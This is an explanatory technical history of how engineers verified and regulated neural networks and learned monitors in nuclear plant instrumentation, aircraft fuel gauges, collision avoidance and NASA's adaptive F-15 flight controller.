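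Advisory computers were generally not built to the standard of safety equipment, so nobody could guarantee that they would work in an emergency. Specialists also worried that operators might trust a realistic display so much that they would stop questioning it. The system would then have some control over the plant, even if it was licensed only to advise. They therefore wanted training to stress that the system only advised.

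Boger, of the Israel Atomic Energy Commission, reviewed neural networks for the same meeting and found the industry slow to accept them in control rooms even as advisers, mainly because of the demands of verification and the dependence on simulated faults. A developer who trained a network on a simulator would face doubts about the simulator's realism, and one who used plant records would be told that they contained too few faults. Boger thought verification and validation would not be possible in either case.

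Both complaints are reasonable, even though they seem to make a demand that no evidence could satisfy. A simulator reflects its designers' understanding of an accident, so a network trained on it will learn their mistakes too.

Boger proposed training only on normal operation. An auto-associative network is trained to reproduce its input readings at its output. Because the information must pass through a narrow middle layer, the network has to learn how the readings normally go together. When something breaks, the output no longer matches the input. Boger tested this on an imaginary 50-component system of tanks, pumps and valves, using 16 units in the middle layer and 500 examples of legitimate transfers. The network detected every test fault and identified the cause of 99 per cent of single faults and 95 per cent of double ones.

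Attitudes differed between countries. In the United States, universities and government laboratories did most of the research, and the utilities did not seem confident in it. In Canada and Japan, companies such as Ontario Hydro and Toshiba did most of the research themselves, and the Point Lepreau plant in Canada was close to installing a monitoring system that included neural networks. Since the technical problems were the same everywhere, some of the American reluctance was probably cultural or commercial. But the Canadian system was for monitoring and diagnosis, so it does not show that Canadian engineers would have let a network trip a reactor. A British survey later found that networks were confined to advisory roles in other industries too.

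### Checking the instruments instead

Sensor checking got closer to approval than any other application. Protection depends on accurate instruments, but their readings drift. US plants traditionally calibrated every safety-related instrument at each refuelling outage. Technicians fed each instrument a series of known signals, checked whether its output was within the permitted error, and adjusted it if necessary.

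Most of this calibration work turned out to be unnecessary. The NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2006) reported that a plant calibrated 50 to 150 channels at $900 to $2,000 each, and that fewer than 5 per cent of them needed any correction. Calibration also exposed technicians to radiation, and they sometimes put a good instrument out of adjustment. Worse, an instrument failure just after one outage might go unnoticed until the next.

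On-line monitoring compares each instrument with an estimate of what it should read while the plant is running. The method that attracted most interest in the United States was the Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), which Argonne National Laboratory developed. It stores sets of readings from healthy operation as the columns of a matrix *A*. For a new set of readings *x*, the basic calculation is:

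```
w = (AᵀA)⁻¹ (Aᵀx)     weights for the stored sets
e = A w               expected readings
r = x − e             differences, or residuals
```

So far, this is ordinary linear regression. MSET replaces the multiplications in the first line with a measure of similarity between sets of readings, so it can handle nonlinear relationships. It counts as a learned component because past data determine its estimates, but it is not a neural network.

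In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US utilities' research body, asked the NRC to let plants calibrate sensors less often if they used on-line monitoring. Technicians would still calibrate at least one of each group of redundant sensors at every outage, plus any that the monitor had flagged. In a group of four, each sensor would be calibrated within four outages, and no sensor would go more than eight years without calibration. Three power reactors were already using MSET by February 2000, according to *Summary of Meeting to Discuss the Staff's Review of EPRI Topical Report* (Olshan, 2000).

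### What the NRC accepted in 2000

The NRC accepted the general concept in July 2000 and attached 14 requirements. Its evaluation, reprinted in EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002), describes the drawbacks. The monitor checks an instrument only at the plant's normal operating point, not at the setpoint where a trip would occur. It compares the instrument with a calculated estimate that is less accurate than a calibration signal and not traceable to a national standard. Technicians would also inspect the instruments less often.

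Some instruments were unsuitable for monitoring because they could fail without their readings changing. In normal operation there is no flow in the auxiliary feedwater line, so its flow meter reads zero. If the meter stuck at zero, the monitor would detect no change.

EPRI replied that the method should be judged as a whole, since it would find a drifting instrument within months instead of at the next outage, and the staff agreed. To deal with the remaining risks, engineers had to set the limits so that a reading inside the acceptable band gave a 95 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence, that drift was within the amount assumed in the safety calculations. An instrument that deviated further would be calibrated at the next outage. If the deviation passed a second limit, the plant would have to declare the channel inoperable at once.

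The monitoring computer also had to be electrically isolated from the safety instruments, and its software had to meet nuclear quality-assurance rules. Engineers had to test it with simulated signals of known accuracy before first use and before each scheduled check.

The NRC staff thought that many algorithms could be suitable and left the choice to the user. EPRI's proposal covered two, but the staff did not review or endorse either. Neural networks were therefore neither approved nor excluded, and a plant that wanted to use one would have had to justify it in its own application.

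The staff were willing to let a learned component influence the maintenance of safety equipment, provided that it passed tests with known inputs and could not interfere with the instruments. That is hard to reconcile with a general hostility to such components. They could be flexible because the monitor's mistakes had limited consequences. If it missed a drifting sensor, the other redundant channels would still be there, and a technician would eventually calibrate the sensor by hand.

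### Why neural networks and licence changes lagged

Neural networks were a serious candidate for monitoring instrument channels. The Halden Reactor Project in Norway had built a neural-network monitor called PEANO, and researchers at Halden, EPRI and an engineering company wrote *On-Line Monitoring of Instrument Channel Performance in Nuclear Power Plant Using PEANO*. The NRC's 2006 review compared auto-associative networks with MSET and with a third method that combined regression with very small networks.

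Neural networks were the most troublesome of the three methods to build. An MSET model took minutes to construct. In a Halden study, a third method took half a day and the auto-associative network took three days, with similar performance. Training could also settle on a poor solution, and networks became impractical much above 30 inputs, although Halden had used more. Engineers therefore had practical reasons to prefer another tool, even without a regulator forbidding networks.

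Licensing was a separate obstacle. To calibrate less often, each plant had to apply for an amendment to its own licence and address every applicable requirement. A plant with 100 channels in groups of four, paying $1,500 per calibration, would still calibrate 25 channels at each outage, plus perhaps four that had drifted. It would save about $106,000 per outage. Shorter outages might add to that, but the plant would have to pay for the analysis, software checks and application.

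Arizona Public Service used the monitoring system on all three reactors at its Palo Verde plant, where the system had detected a failed temperature sensor and a failing pump seal. In 2005, the NRC's reviewers wrote that the company had not decided whether a license amendment was worth the cost. Without one, it could still get most of the diagnostic benefit as long as it kept calibrating sensors by hand. In Britain, Sizewell B also used a monitoring service, and its owner hoped to extend the method to nearly 2,500 transmitters, according to EPRI.

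In August 2021, 21 years after accepting the concept, the NRC approved a fuller version of on-line monitoring as a way to extend calibration intervals for safety-related pressure, level and flow transmitters. The method was set out in a report by AMS, a company that specialises in instrument testing. Engineers can also monitor transmitters by averaging the readings of redundant instruments, so the approval does not mean the NRC has approved machine learning.

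### From 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear uses. It offers non-binding considerations for developers, such as weighing an AI system's degree of autonomy against the consequences of its failure. A study for the NRC that year looked for gaps in the US rules, such as passages that assume a person will carry out an action. Neither document licenses a learned component for use in a protection system.

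The calibration question came up again in July 2025, when the PWR Owners Group, which represents operators of pressurised water reactors, sent the NRC a comparison of monitoring methods (*Transmittal of "Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices"*, 2025). The comparison, Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025), tests a machine-learned model against several kinds of average on a steam generator's four water-level transmitters, one of which drifted.

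The simple average did badly, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the four transmitters normally read 60, 64, 60 and 52. Their average is 59, and the second transmitter is 5 above it. If that transmitter drifts down to 60, the average becomes 58 and the gap shrinks to 2, so the faulty transmitter looks healthier than before. A model that has learned the usual pattern still estimates 64, which gives an error of 4. In Westinghouse's test, the learned model's estimates stayed accurate throughout the drift. But this was a demonstration on one drift event and one set of instruments, and Westinghouse sells such software.

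Westinghouse also describes a version of the average that learns each instrument's usual offset, which would catch the drift in this example. A more complicated model therefore has less of an advantage than the comparison with a simple average suggests.

In February 2026 the NRC issued its *Final Safety Evaluation for Topical Report Revision 0 of the WCAP-18810-P/NP*, which assesses a Westinghouse proposal to replace some manual tests on a digital safety platform with continuous or periodic self-diagnostics. There is no sign that these built-in checks use machine learning. Still, the evaluation shows that the regulator will consider changing how plants test protection equipment when a supplier makes a detailed case.

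### Why no network trips a reactor

By late 2026, no nuclear regulator was publicly known to have approved a learned component for a protection function at a power reactor. Engineers give several reasons of varying strength.

Separation is the most familiar. US rules require engineers to keep protection far enough apart from control that a failed control component leaves the required protection intact. This is a good reason to isolate an advisory network from the trip circuits, but not to reject a network designed as part of the protection system, which would be on the protected side of the barrier.

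The preference for simple and diverse equipment applies more directly to that case. In slides from 2026, the supplier Mirion lists the principles of its safety platform as independence, redundancy, diversity, defence in depth and predictability, "on a foundation of simplicity". Marketing slides are evidence of what nuclear customers want to hear, and there is a technical basis for wanting simplicity and diversity. Four channels that run the same frozen network will make the same mistake on the same readings, so voting among them does not protect against it. Identical copies of conventional software share this weakness, but code that only compares a reading with a setpoint is short enough for engineers to review line by line.

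Diversity could also be a reason to use a network. Boger suggested that operators would have more confidence in advice when two quite different techniques agreed. A designer might go further and let a network add trips to those of the conventional system without ever blocking one. The network could not then prevent a necessary trip, but if it misclassified a harmless disturbance, it would shut down the plant. A forced shutdown costs money and puts the equipment through another transient.

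The scarcity of failure data is harder to overcome. It is much easier to show that a network recognises healthy operation than to show that it will respond correctly to a pipe break. Simulated accidents help only as far as engineers can show that the simulator is accurate.

Cost also discourages suppliers from trying to license a learned trip function. Mirion tells customers that they start from a platform the NRC has already reviewed, so the remaining review concerns their own application. A supplier of a learned trip function would not have that advantage. The first customer would also gain little, because most protective actions depend on comparing a measurement with a limit, which conventional equipment already does well. A network might recognise some accidents before any single measurement reached its limit, as Uhrig's did in two of the seven simulated cases, but a supplier would have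 to show that the extra seconds or minutes justified the added complexity.

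## Small frozen networks that could be checked

Nuclear engineers did not trust a network's response to readings unlike its training data. From the mid-1990s, a few engineers in Britain and in the American avionics industry argued that this problem could be solved if the network was small and frozen, with only a few inputs, each with a known range. Engineers could then analyse the finished network directly, so it would not matter that training is unpredictable.

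### Assessing a network like other software

The British work began at Aston University in Birmingham, in a joint project with Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses safety and quality. In a master's thesis at Aston, Paven (1996) wrote that there was no established method for validating systems containing neural networks. Paven also denied that a network was the "black box" it appeared to be.

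Nabney, Paven and colleagues, in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, separated the program that runs a network from the weights. The program is small and stays the same whatever the network has learned, so assessors can check it by existing methods. Nabney's team compared the program to a compiler and the weights to the machine code it produces. Nobody can read weights as they would source code, so assessors had to evaluate a network statistically. The team thought this might even help, because safety cases typically set a limit on the probability of failure.

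Under the guidelines by Nabney and colleagues, an assessor checks both how the developers worked and how the network performed in tests. Developers have to control the training data as carefully as any other project document, because the data has become part of the program. They must also record the random numbers that started each training run so that someone else can repeat it. For safety-critical uses, Nabney and colleagues also wanted the system to check for unfamiliar inputs in service.

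Software assessors from Lloyd's Register helped try out the guidelines on two applications. Questar, which Oxford University developed with Oxford Instruments, uses a network to track how awake a patient is from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. An expert needed about an hour to score a night's sleep by hand in 30-second steps, while Questar took ten seconds and used one-second steps. The developers had tested it thoroughly, but they had set performance targets only at the end of the project and had not asked clinicians how much each kind of mistake would matter. Questar also tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness and had no check for such data. Reifman found much the same weakness in nuclear diagnosis.

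The other application was a prototype for engine management. A conventional engine controller looks up ignition timing and fuel injection in tables, using the engine's load, speed and temperature. Engineers fill in the tables by tuning an engine experimentally, which is slow, so they leave many entries empty and the software interpolates. The Aston team wanted a network to replace the interpolation. The assessors thought the technical work was good, but the team had not ranked its objectives by priority and had assumed, without testing, that the noise in the data followed a simple pattern.

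Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors should be able to check a carefully developed network about as effectively as conventional software. The case studies support this only modestly. Questar is a diagnostic aid, the engine network was at an early stage, and many of the faults concerned documentation and specification, which are often poor in ordinary software too. They admitted that parts of the guidelines relied on rules of thumb, which they considered undesirable at the highest integrity levels.

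### What a safety argument would need

In 2001, Lisboa surveyed the industrial use of safety-related neural networks for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Two years later, Kurd and Kelly cited the survey in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* and wrote that networks in medicine, industrial control and defence had stayed in advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for them. Researchers had concentrated on making networks more accurate rather than on showing that they were safe.

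Kurd and Kelly, who worked at the University of York, set out four criteria for such an argument:

| Criterion | Evidence it demands |
|---|---|
| The network has learned the intended function, or a safe part of it | Analysis of the neurons and weights that explains what the network computes |
| Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Assurance that learning stays within limits taken from a hazard analysis, and that the network does not forget correct responses |
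| It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set (optional in some applications) | A mechanism that detects and suppresses such inputs, or a demonstration that the network stays in a safe state |
| It does not create hazardous outputs | Monitors or limits on the output that work whatever the input |

Freezing the network meets most of the demand for predictable behaviour, and Kurd and Kelly suggested allowing learning during development but not in service. Conventional software can reject out-of-range inputs and limit the network's outputs. It is harder to show that the network has learned the intended function. Kurd and Kelly did not think studying inputs and outputs would be enough, and they hoped for designs in which each parameter had a meaning an engineer could describe.

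Nabney and colleagues had been willing to rely on statistical tests. This disagreement about evidence matters because a network can do well on thousands of test samples and still be badly wrong somewhere between them. An engineer in the aircraft industry found a way to cover the inputs between the samples without assigning a meaning to any neuron.

### A fuel gauge with a guaranteed error

Aircraft often carry fuel in their wings. The fuel moves when the aircraft pitches or rolls, and the tanks have awkward shapes, so no simple formula turns sensor readings into a quantity of fuel. Engineers conventionally build a detailed computer model of the tank, store its results in a table and have the flight software interpolate between the entries. The table takes up a lot of memory. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, describes how the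 American companies Goodrich and Barron Associates used the same detailed model to train a compact network to replace the table.

Zakrzewski, an engineer at Goodrich, worked out how to verify the gauge's frozen network. In a patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, Zakrzewski argues that people call networks unpredictable because they confuse training with operation. The frozen network is deterministic, so it is another way to store a function. If engineers can certify a table, they should be able to certify a network whose outputs stay close enough to the table's values.

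Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, starts by measuring the network's error on a uniform grid of inputs. At each grid point, the engineers subtract the table's value from the network's output. So far this is ordinary testing. To cover the space between the points, they also need a limit *K* on how fast the network's output can change, like the one for the railway obstacle detector. They can calculate it from the weights. For a network like the reactor-trip example, one such limit is:

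```
K = g * ( |v1|*√(a1² + b1²) + |v2|*√(a2² + b2²) + |v3|*√(a3² + b3²) )
```

Here *g* is the steepest slope of the function inside each hidden unit, which is 1 for the max function in the example. A unit with input weights 0.3 and 0.4 and an output weight of 2 adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to *K*. *K* is a Lipschitz constant. The table has one too, and the error can change no faster than the sum of the two.

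A gauge with a single input, the aircraft's pitch, shows how this works. Say that the network overestimates the fuel by 2 kg at a pitch of 3 degrees and by 4 kg at 4 degrees, and that the error cannot change by more than 6 kg per degree. At *t* degrees past the first point, the error is at most 2 + 6*t*. It also has to return to 4 kg at the next point, so it is at most 4 + 6(1 − *t*). The two lines cross at *t* = 2/3, where both equal 6. The error in this cell of the grid therefore never exceeds 6 kg. In general, for errors *e1* and *e2* at points a distance *d* apart:

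```
largest possible error = (e1 + e2)/2 + K*d/2
```

Halving the spacing would reduce the last term from 3 kg to 1.5 kg. The same reasoning applied from below gives a smallest possible error of zero here.

With several inputs, each cell is a box, and the calculation uses the errors at all its corners. Zakrzewski's patent also uses the slopes of both functions at the corners, which gives tighter limits. The engineers repeat the calculation for every cell and keep the worst result, which limits the error across the whole range of inputs, including untested points. If the limit is too loose, they can use a finer grid. The software can clip inputs outside the range to the range, as it would for a table.

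The method largely replaces the missing low-level requirements. The table specifies the right output for every input, so engineers can check the network against it without tracing individual weights. They can also rule out overtraining, in which a network fits its training examples but behaves badly between them.

A network that works directly from sensors is harder to check, because the readings are redundant and noisy. Zakrzewski therefore lays the grid over the physical state of the tank, including its attitude and the height of the fuel. A model calculates what the sensors would read in each state, and the engineers add an allowance for noise. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and Zakrzewski accepts that certifiers might have to approve the model and the sensors as well. But engineers would also have to trust a model of the tank if they used a conventional table.

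### The limit on the number of inputs

A later version of the gauge shows why the choice of grid matters. Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, describe a network that receives 12 readings, from nine pressure sensors and from measurements of acceleration in three directions. Apart from noise, these readings depend on only four quantities, namely the mass of fuel, the aircraft's roll and pitch, and the air pressure. If engineers put 20 grid points on each axis, there are 19 intervals between them, and the number of cells is:

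```
4 physical quantities:   19^4  = 130,321
12 sensor readings:      19^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^15
```

Zakrzewski assumed that a computer of the early 2000s could evaluate the network and the table 20 million times a second. At that speed, checking the grid over four quantities takes about a hundredth of a second, and checking the grid over 12 readings takes six and a half years. By his figures, a grid over 20 inputs, with slightly more points per input, would take over four hundred billion years. Faster computers help little, because every extra input multiplies the work by about 20. A network that also receives earlier readings soon has too many inputs to check this way, since each earlier reading counts as another input.

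### Random samples instead of a grid

To escape this growth, Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, proposed testing the network at random points. Let *p* be the probability that a random input gives an unacceptable error. The chance that *M* independent samples all miss these inputs is (1 − *p*)^*M*. Engineers choose a failure probability *ε* that they want to rule out and a small chance *δ* of being misled. If no sample fails, they need:

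```
M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)      which is about ln(1/δ) / ε
```

The formula does not depend on the number of inputs. For *ε* = 10⁻⁹ and *δ* = 10⁻⁶, the number of samples, *M*, is about 14 billion. Testing them would take less than 12 minutes at 20 million evaluations a second, but much longer if each one needed a slow simulation of the tank. A more general formula would require about 7 × 10¹⁸ samples. Zakrzewski avoided needing that many by considering only the case in which every sample passes, since a single failure would mean the network had not met its limits anyway.

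The method gives up the guarantee. A small region of bad inputs may remain, and the engineers don't learn where it is or how large the error could be there. The samples also have to match the distribution of conditions that the aircraft will meet. Sidrane and colleagues object that the safety claim fails if this distribution is even slightly wrong. Zakrzewski defends the method by arguing that any statistical calculation of aircraft reliability needs assumptions of this kind.

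That defence is incomplete, because the 10⁻⁹ figure applies to one evaluation of the network, whereas aircraft engineers set their target per flight hour. A gauge that updates every second makes 3,600 estimates an hour. Successive estimates are also not independent, so if an aircraft holds an attitude in which the network is wrong, the gauge may stay wrong until the attitude changes.

### No sign that the gauge was certified

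Wilkinson and colleagues thought that freezing the network removed most of what was special about it. In the part of the study by NASA's Langley Research Center, they wrote that the concerns about using it were "much the same as would be expressed for a conventional approach", provided engineers had thoroughly reviewed its nonlinear behaviour. They also noted that the training data must express everything the gauge is meant to do. Their harder questions were about systems that keep learning in flight. The study does not represent FAA policy.

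The gauge's developers approached the regulator. In *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002) extended the method to networks built from polynomials and wrote that the FAA was qualifying a software tool based on it. Qualification would have let engineers rely on the tool's results when they applied for certification. No public record shows that the FAA finished qualifying the tool or certified an aircraft with such a gauge.

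Later accounts suggest that the gauge never entered service. Sidrane and colleagues wrote in 2022 that certification requirements had largely prevented the use of neural networks on aircraft. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw stated in *ML meets aerospace* (2024) that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. A statement that broad could overlook one small network in a fuel system, but people who wanted to certify networks would have had good reason to mention a precedent. If the gauge never entered service, the reason is unknown. Regulators may have been cautious, or customers may have seen little benefit in replacing a table that worked.

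The idea of a small frozen network that could be checked persisted. In the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute's *AFE 87* (2020), a group from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and other organisations concluded that the first learned components in commercial aviation would be frozen. Zakrzewski, by then at Collins Aerospace, contributed to the report. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a later agreement between Collins and the FAA on how to certify a compact frozen network. That network, however, only recommends cruising levels to pilots and is rated at design assurance level (DAL) D.

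### Proof by solver

Newer methods replace most of the grid with a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of mathematical constraints or proves that there are none. Engineers write the network and the behaviour they want to exclude as constraints. Any solution gives an input that makes the network misbehave, and a proof that no solution exists rules out that behaviour over the whole range of inputs.

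The main difficulty is the max function in each hidden unit, because its graph has a corner. Engineers can get around this with a variable *z* that is either 0 or 1. If the unit computes *t* = max(0, *x*), and *x* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the constraints are:

```
t ≥ 0          t ≥ x
t ≤ u*z        t ≤ x − l*(1 − z)
```

When *z* is 1, the two constraints on the right force *t* to equal *x*. When *z* is 0, the two on the left force *t* to be zero. Once the solver has chosen a *z* for every unit, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic. But *n* units allow up to 2^*n* combinations of *z* values. Solvers can rule out many of these at once, though the work may still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

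Sidrane and colleagues applied this to their fuel gauge, a network with three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 units. They also replaced the curved equations for the tank with straight-line upper and lower limits, and used the solver to find the largest possible gap between true and estimated fuel mass. Zakrzewski's grid method handled only one hidden layer and compared the network with a table, whereas theirs used the sensor equations. The shape of the tank still came from a table, so they had to divide the problem into 7,488 cells. The calculation took 1.52 hours on 148 processor cores.

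The worst error was about 15 per cent, and in most cells the largest error was between 5 and 10 per cent. Sidrane and colleagues suggested that the network might need retraining. They had also tried 63,000 random samples at each level of fuel, and the largest errors in those samples were much smaller. When they ran the solver's worst cases through the original equations, the errors came close to the proven limit, so random testing had missed real faults. Random tests that find no large errors therefore reveal little about the worst case. This doesn't refute Zakrzewski's sampling method, which estimates how often a limit is exceeded and not how large the error can get.

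Even this proof covers only noise of up to three standard deviations in each of the 12 readings, which accounts for 96.81 per cent of the possible combinations of noise. In the other 3 per cent, the error could be larger.

### Collision avoidance

The best-known networks in this line of work come from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculate in advance a score for each possible instruction, such as a weak left turn or a strong right turn, in each situation, and store the scores in tables. In flight, the system selects the instruction with the best score. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the table for horizontal manoeuvres still exceeds 2 gigabytes after engineers reduced it by a factor of about 180. A recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

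*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that neural networks could replace the table and perform as well in simulations. Splitting the table into parts and training a small network on each made running the networks as fast as looking up values in the original table. But simulations cover a finite number of encounters, and one wrong instruction could turn an aircraft towards another.

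In 2017, researchers introduced Reluplex, a solver for deep neural networks, and used it to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center regard this as evidence that small networks can be formally verified. They add that the computation Reluplex requires grows exponentially with network size, and that the method is better suited to checking limited regions of the input than to checking every instruction the network could output.

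Checks of this kind have found unwanted behaviour in a different collision-avoidance network, from Boeing. Cofer (2023), of Collins Aerospace, reports an analysis with another solver, Marabou, in the slides *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The network always turned its own aircraft away when two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but not always when the other aircraft was approaching and had reached the minimum distance. This result supports the method, since engineers would want to find such a fault before anyone relied on the network.

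A correct instruction at one moment does not guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) therefore used solvers to find which instructions a network could give in each region, then calculated every way the encounter could develop. This proved that simplified systems inspired by ACAS X were safe with either horizontal or vertical manoeuvres. The proof assumes limits on how the aircraft move. Some encounters could become unsafe under looser limits, but Julian showed that changes to the controller, such as a lower penalty for issuing alerts, could restore the guarantee.

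Christensen and colleagues take a simpler approach and keep part of the table. They compare the network with the table at every grid point and store the correct answer wherever the two disagree. In flight, the software checks these exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Even a poor network is safe this way, but it needs a longer list of exceptions. Their best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units and represented at least 97 per cent of the data correctly. The network and its exceptions together took up almost a thousand times less space than the horizontal table, and over ten times less than the vertical one.

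The guarantee covers all the grid points but not the values between them, where a real aircraft will nearly always be. Zakrzewski's method was designed for this problem. Cofer lists another option for simple systems, which is to round the inputs so that the network only receives values from the grid. The tables in the 2026 work are also simplified, up to ten thousand times smaller than those in the full specifications.

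### How large a network can engineers verify?

The difficulty of checking a network depends on the range of inputs and what engineers want to prove as well as on its size, so there is no fixed limit on the number of weights. The fuel gauge of Sidrane and colleagues has about 3,300 weights, and they wrote in 2022 that their method could not handle the largest modern networks, which have a million or more. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still cited a comparison of tools for collision avoidance in which no tool both gave complete answers and handled large problems. Their own networks have at most a few hundred hidden units, and they checked them by running every grid point rather than using a solver.

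Cofer proposed in 2023 that regulators should accept small networks even at DAL A. The inputs would have to be a few measurements, each with a known minimum and maximum, which excludes images. Developers would also have to follow a detailed process for data and training, and justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. They could justify that claim with formal proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Cofer counts fuel measurement and ACAS Xu among the simpler uses of machine learning in aviation.

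Cofer also concedes that these simple uses don't need machine learning, since alternatives exist and the network only saves memory or computing time. The position is therefore of limited use to engineers who want networks to do new things. Like Aravantinos and Diehl, Nabney and colleagues saw networks mainly as a tool for tasks that engineers cannot program well, such as understanding speech. Such tasks have no table of correct answers, so engineers would have nothing to compare the network with in each cell of the grid.

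## Avionics: from research flights to draft rules with a ceiling

Engineers also cannot write a table of correct answers for flying a damaged aircraft, because they cannot list in advance every way a tail surface might jam or break. In 2006 NASA let a neural network learn to compensate for such failures while an F-15 was flying. No airliner is known to have used a network like it, and Europe's draft rules would still bar online learning from safety-related systems. But regulators have moved towards accepting frozen networks, which do not learn during operation. They and much of the aviation industry now agree that developers may certify a learned component through a new assurance process, as long as its failure could do only limited harm.

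### An F-15 with two kinds of network

Pilots have sometimes survived serious damage to their controls. Burken and Larson wanted to reduce "the amount of skill and luck required for survival" (*Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, 2009). NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System flew on a heavily modified F-15 with canards, small control surfaces ahead of the wings.

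*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes the first version of the system, which combined a frozen network with one that learned online. Engineers trained the frozen network on a model of the aircraft to supply stability coefficients, which describe how the aircraft responds to its own motion and to its controls. The online network received these coefficients, along with estimates that other software made during the flight, and learned what had changed.

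Mackall's team advised engineers to check the frozen network by comparing its outputs with the correct values, looking for unexpected jumps between the wind-tunnel data points, and confirming that the weights had not changed when they were loaded onto the aircraft. For the online network, the team wrote that NASA was still looking for suitable methods.

NASA then built a second version in which a network directly corrected the controls. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, engineers switched it on in 2006 and let it learn in real time while they injected failures through the flight control system.

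In this version, software first works out how a healthy F-15 should respond to the pilot's stick and pedals. A conventional controller then calculates how to move the control surfaces to get that response. If part of the tail has jammed, the aircraft responds differently, and the network learns a correction from the error. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the rules, which in simplified notation are:

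```
U     = Wᵀ B                      correction added to the controls
dW/dt = −G (Z B + L |Z| W)        how the weights change in flight
```

*B* combines sensor readings with control commands, *W* holds the weights, and *Z* measures the error in the aircraft's response. *G* sets the speed of learning, and *L* sets how strongly the last term pulls the weights back towards zero. Suppose a network has one weight that starts at zero, with *B* = 1, *G* = 2 and *L* = 0.1. If the error stays at −0.5, the weight grows by 1 per second at first, then more slowly, and settles at 10. If *L* were zero, the weight would keep growing for as long as the error lasted.

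Larson and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that the weights and the tracking error stay within bounds. But a bounded weight could still be too large, since a weight of 10 might already move the tail too far. Burken and Larson report that the project tried to use such methods to determine whether the aircraft would remain stable, but that the attempt "was not conclusive".

Software simulated the failures. It could lock the left stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, at an angle of up to 4 degrees, or change how the canards responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow. A multiplier of −0.5, for instance, made that response half its normal size and reversed its direction.

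### A limiter around the network

The F-15 had four flight control computers, which NASA graded Level A. The network ran on a single research processor, graded Level B, with no second copy to check it against. The team therefore assumed that the processor might at any moment command a sudden, full movement of a control surface. If that happened, the team required that the return to conventional control change the vertical acceleration by no more than 2 g and the sideways acceleration by no more than 0.5 g. It also limited the load on the structure to 80 per cent of what it was designed for.

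The team first tried switching the network off whenever the aircraft exceeded a set limit, but that was too late. In one simulation, a faulty command pitched the nose up, the software disengaged the network at 6 g, and momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

The solution was a "floating limiter" that ran on the flight control computers. It let the network's command change as fast as the control surfaces could move, but only inside a window that followed the command slowly. A command that moved back and forth stayed inside the window, while one that kept going in the same direction soon reached the edge. The limiter then slowed the command to the speed of the window, signaled the network to stop learning, and started a timer. If a pitch command stayed at the edge for a tenth of a second, the conventional controller took over. With the limiter, the acceleration in the same simulated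 fault reached only about 2.3 g.

Engineers then simulated rolls and hard turns, inserting a faulty command at a different half-second point in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. In a few cases the limiter was so effective that it disengaged the network almost immediately, typically during the largest simulated failures, when a pilot would most want help. The engineers worked around this in the simulator by using recorded inputs from a human pilot, who could compensate for some of the lost stability.

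In flight, the limiter disengaged the network 14 times. Larson and colleagues also compared the simulator's predictions with a flight in which the left stabilator locked at 20,000 feet. The engineers later fed the pilot's recorded control movements into the simulator, and the simulated motion closely matched the real motion. The network's commands matched too, except in yaw, where they were very small. This agreement matters because so much of the safety evidence came from simulation.

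Before the 2006 flights, NASA also recorded a lesson in *Lessons Learned* (2005). Its title refers to problems with combining the conventional controller and an adaptive network when control surfaces fail. Engineers had originally tuned that controller for an undamaged aircraft.

Burken and Larson conclude that they verified the system by limiting what the network could send to the flight computers. This gave them evidence that a wrong command would do little harm, but not that the network would learn the right one. That was enough for research flights at 15,000 to 35,000 feet in an aircraft that was not actually damaged, because the conventional controller could always take over. But a conventional controller might be unable to fly an airliner with a broken tail. Burken and Larson listed "How can we certify a Neural Network?" among their questions and warned that their talk would leave some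 of those questions unanswered.

### Why online learning stayed off airliners

Airliners already use a limited form of adaptation called gain scheduling. A flight controller's gains determine how strongly it reacts. Engineers store a set of gains for each of many combinations of speed, altitude and aircraft configuration, and the flight computer selects the right set. Since the list is finite, engineers can test every set under the conditions they chose it for.

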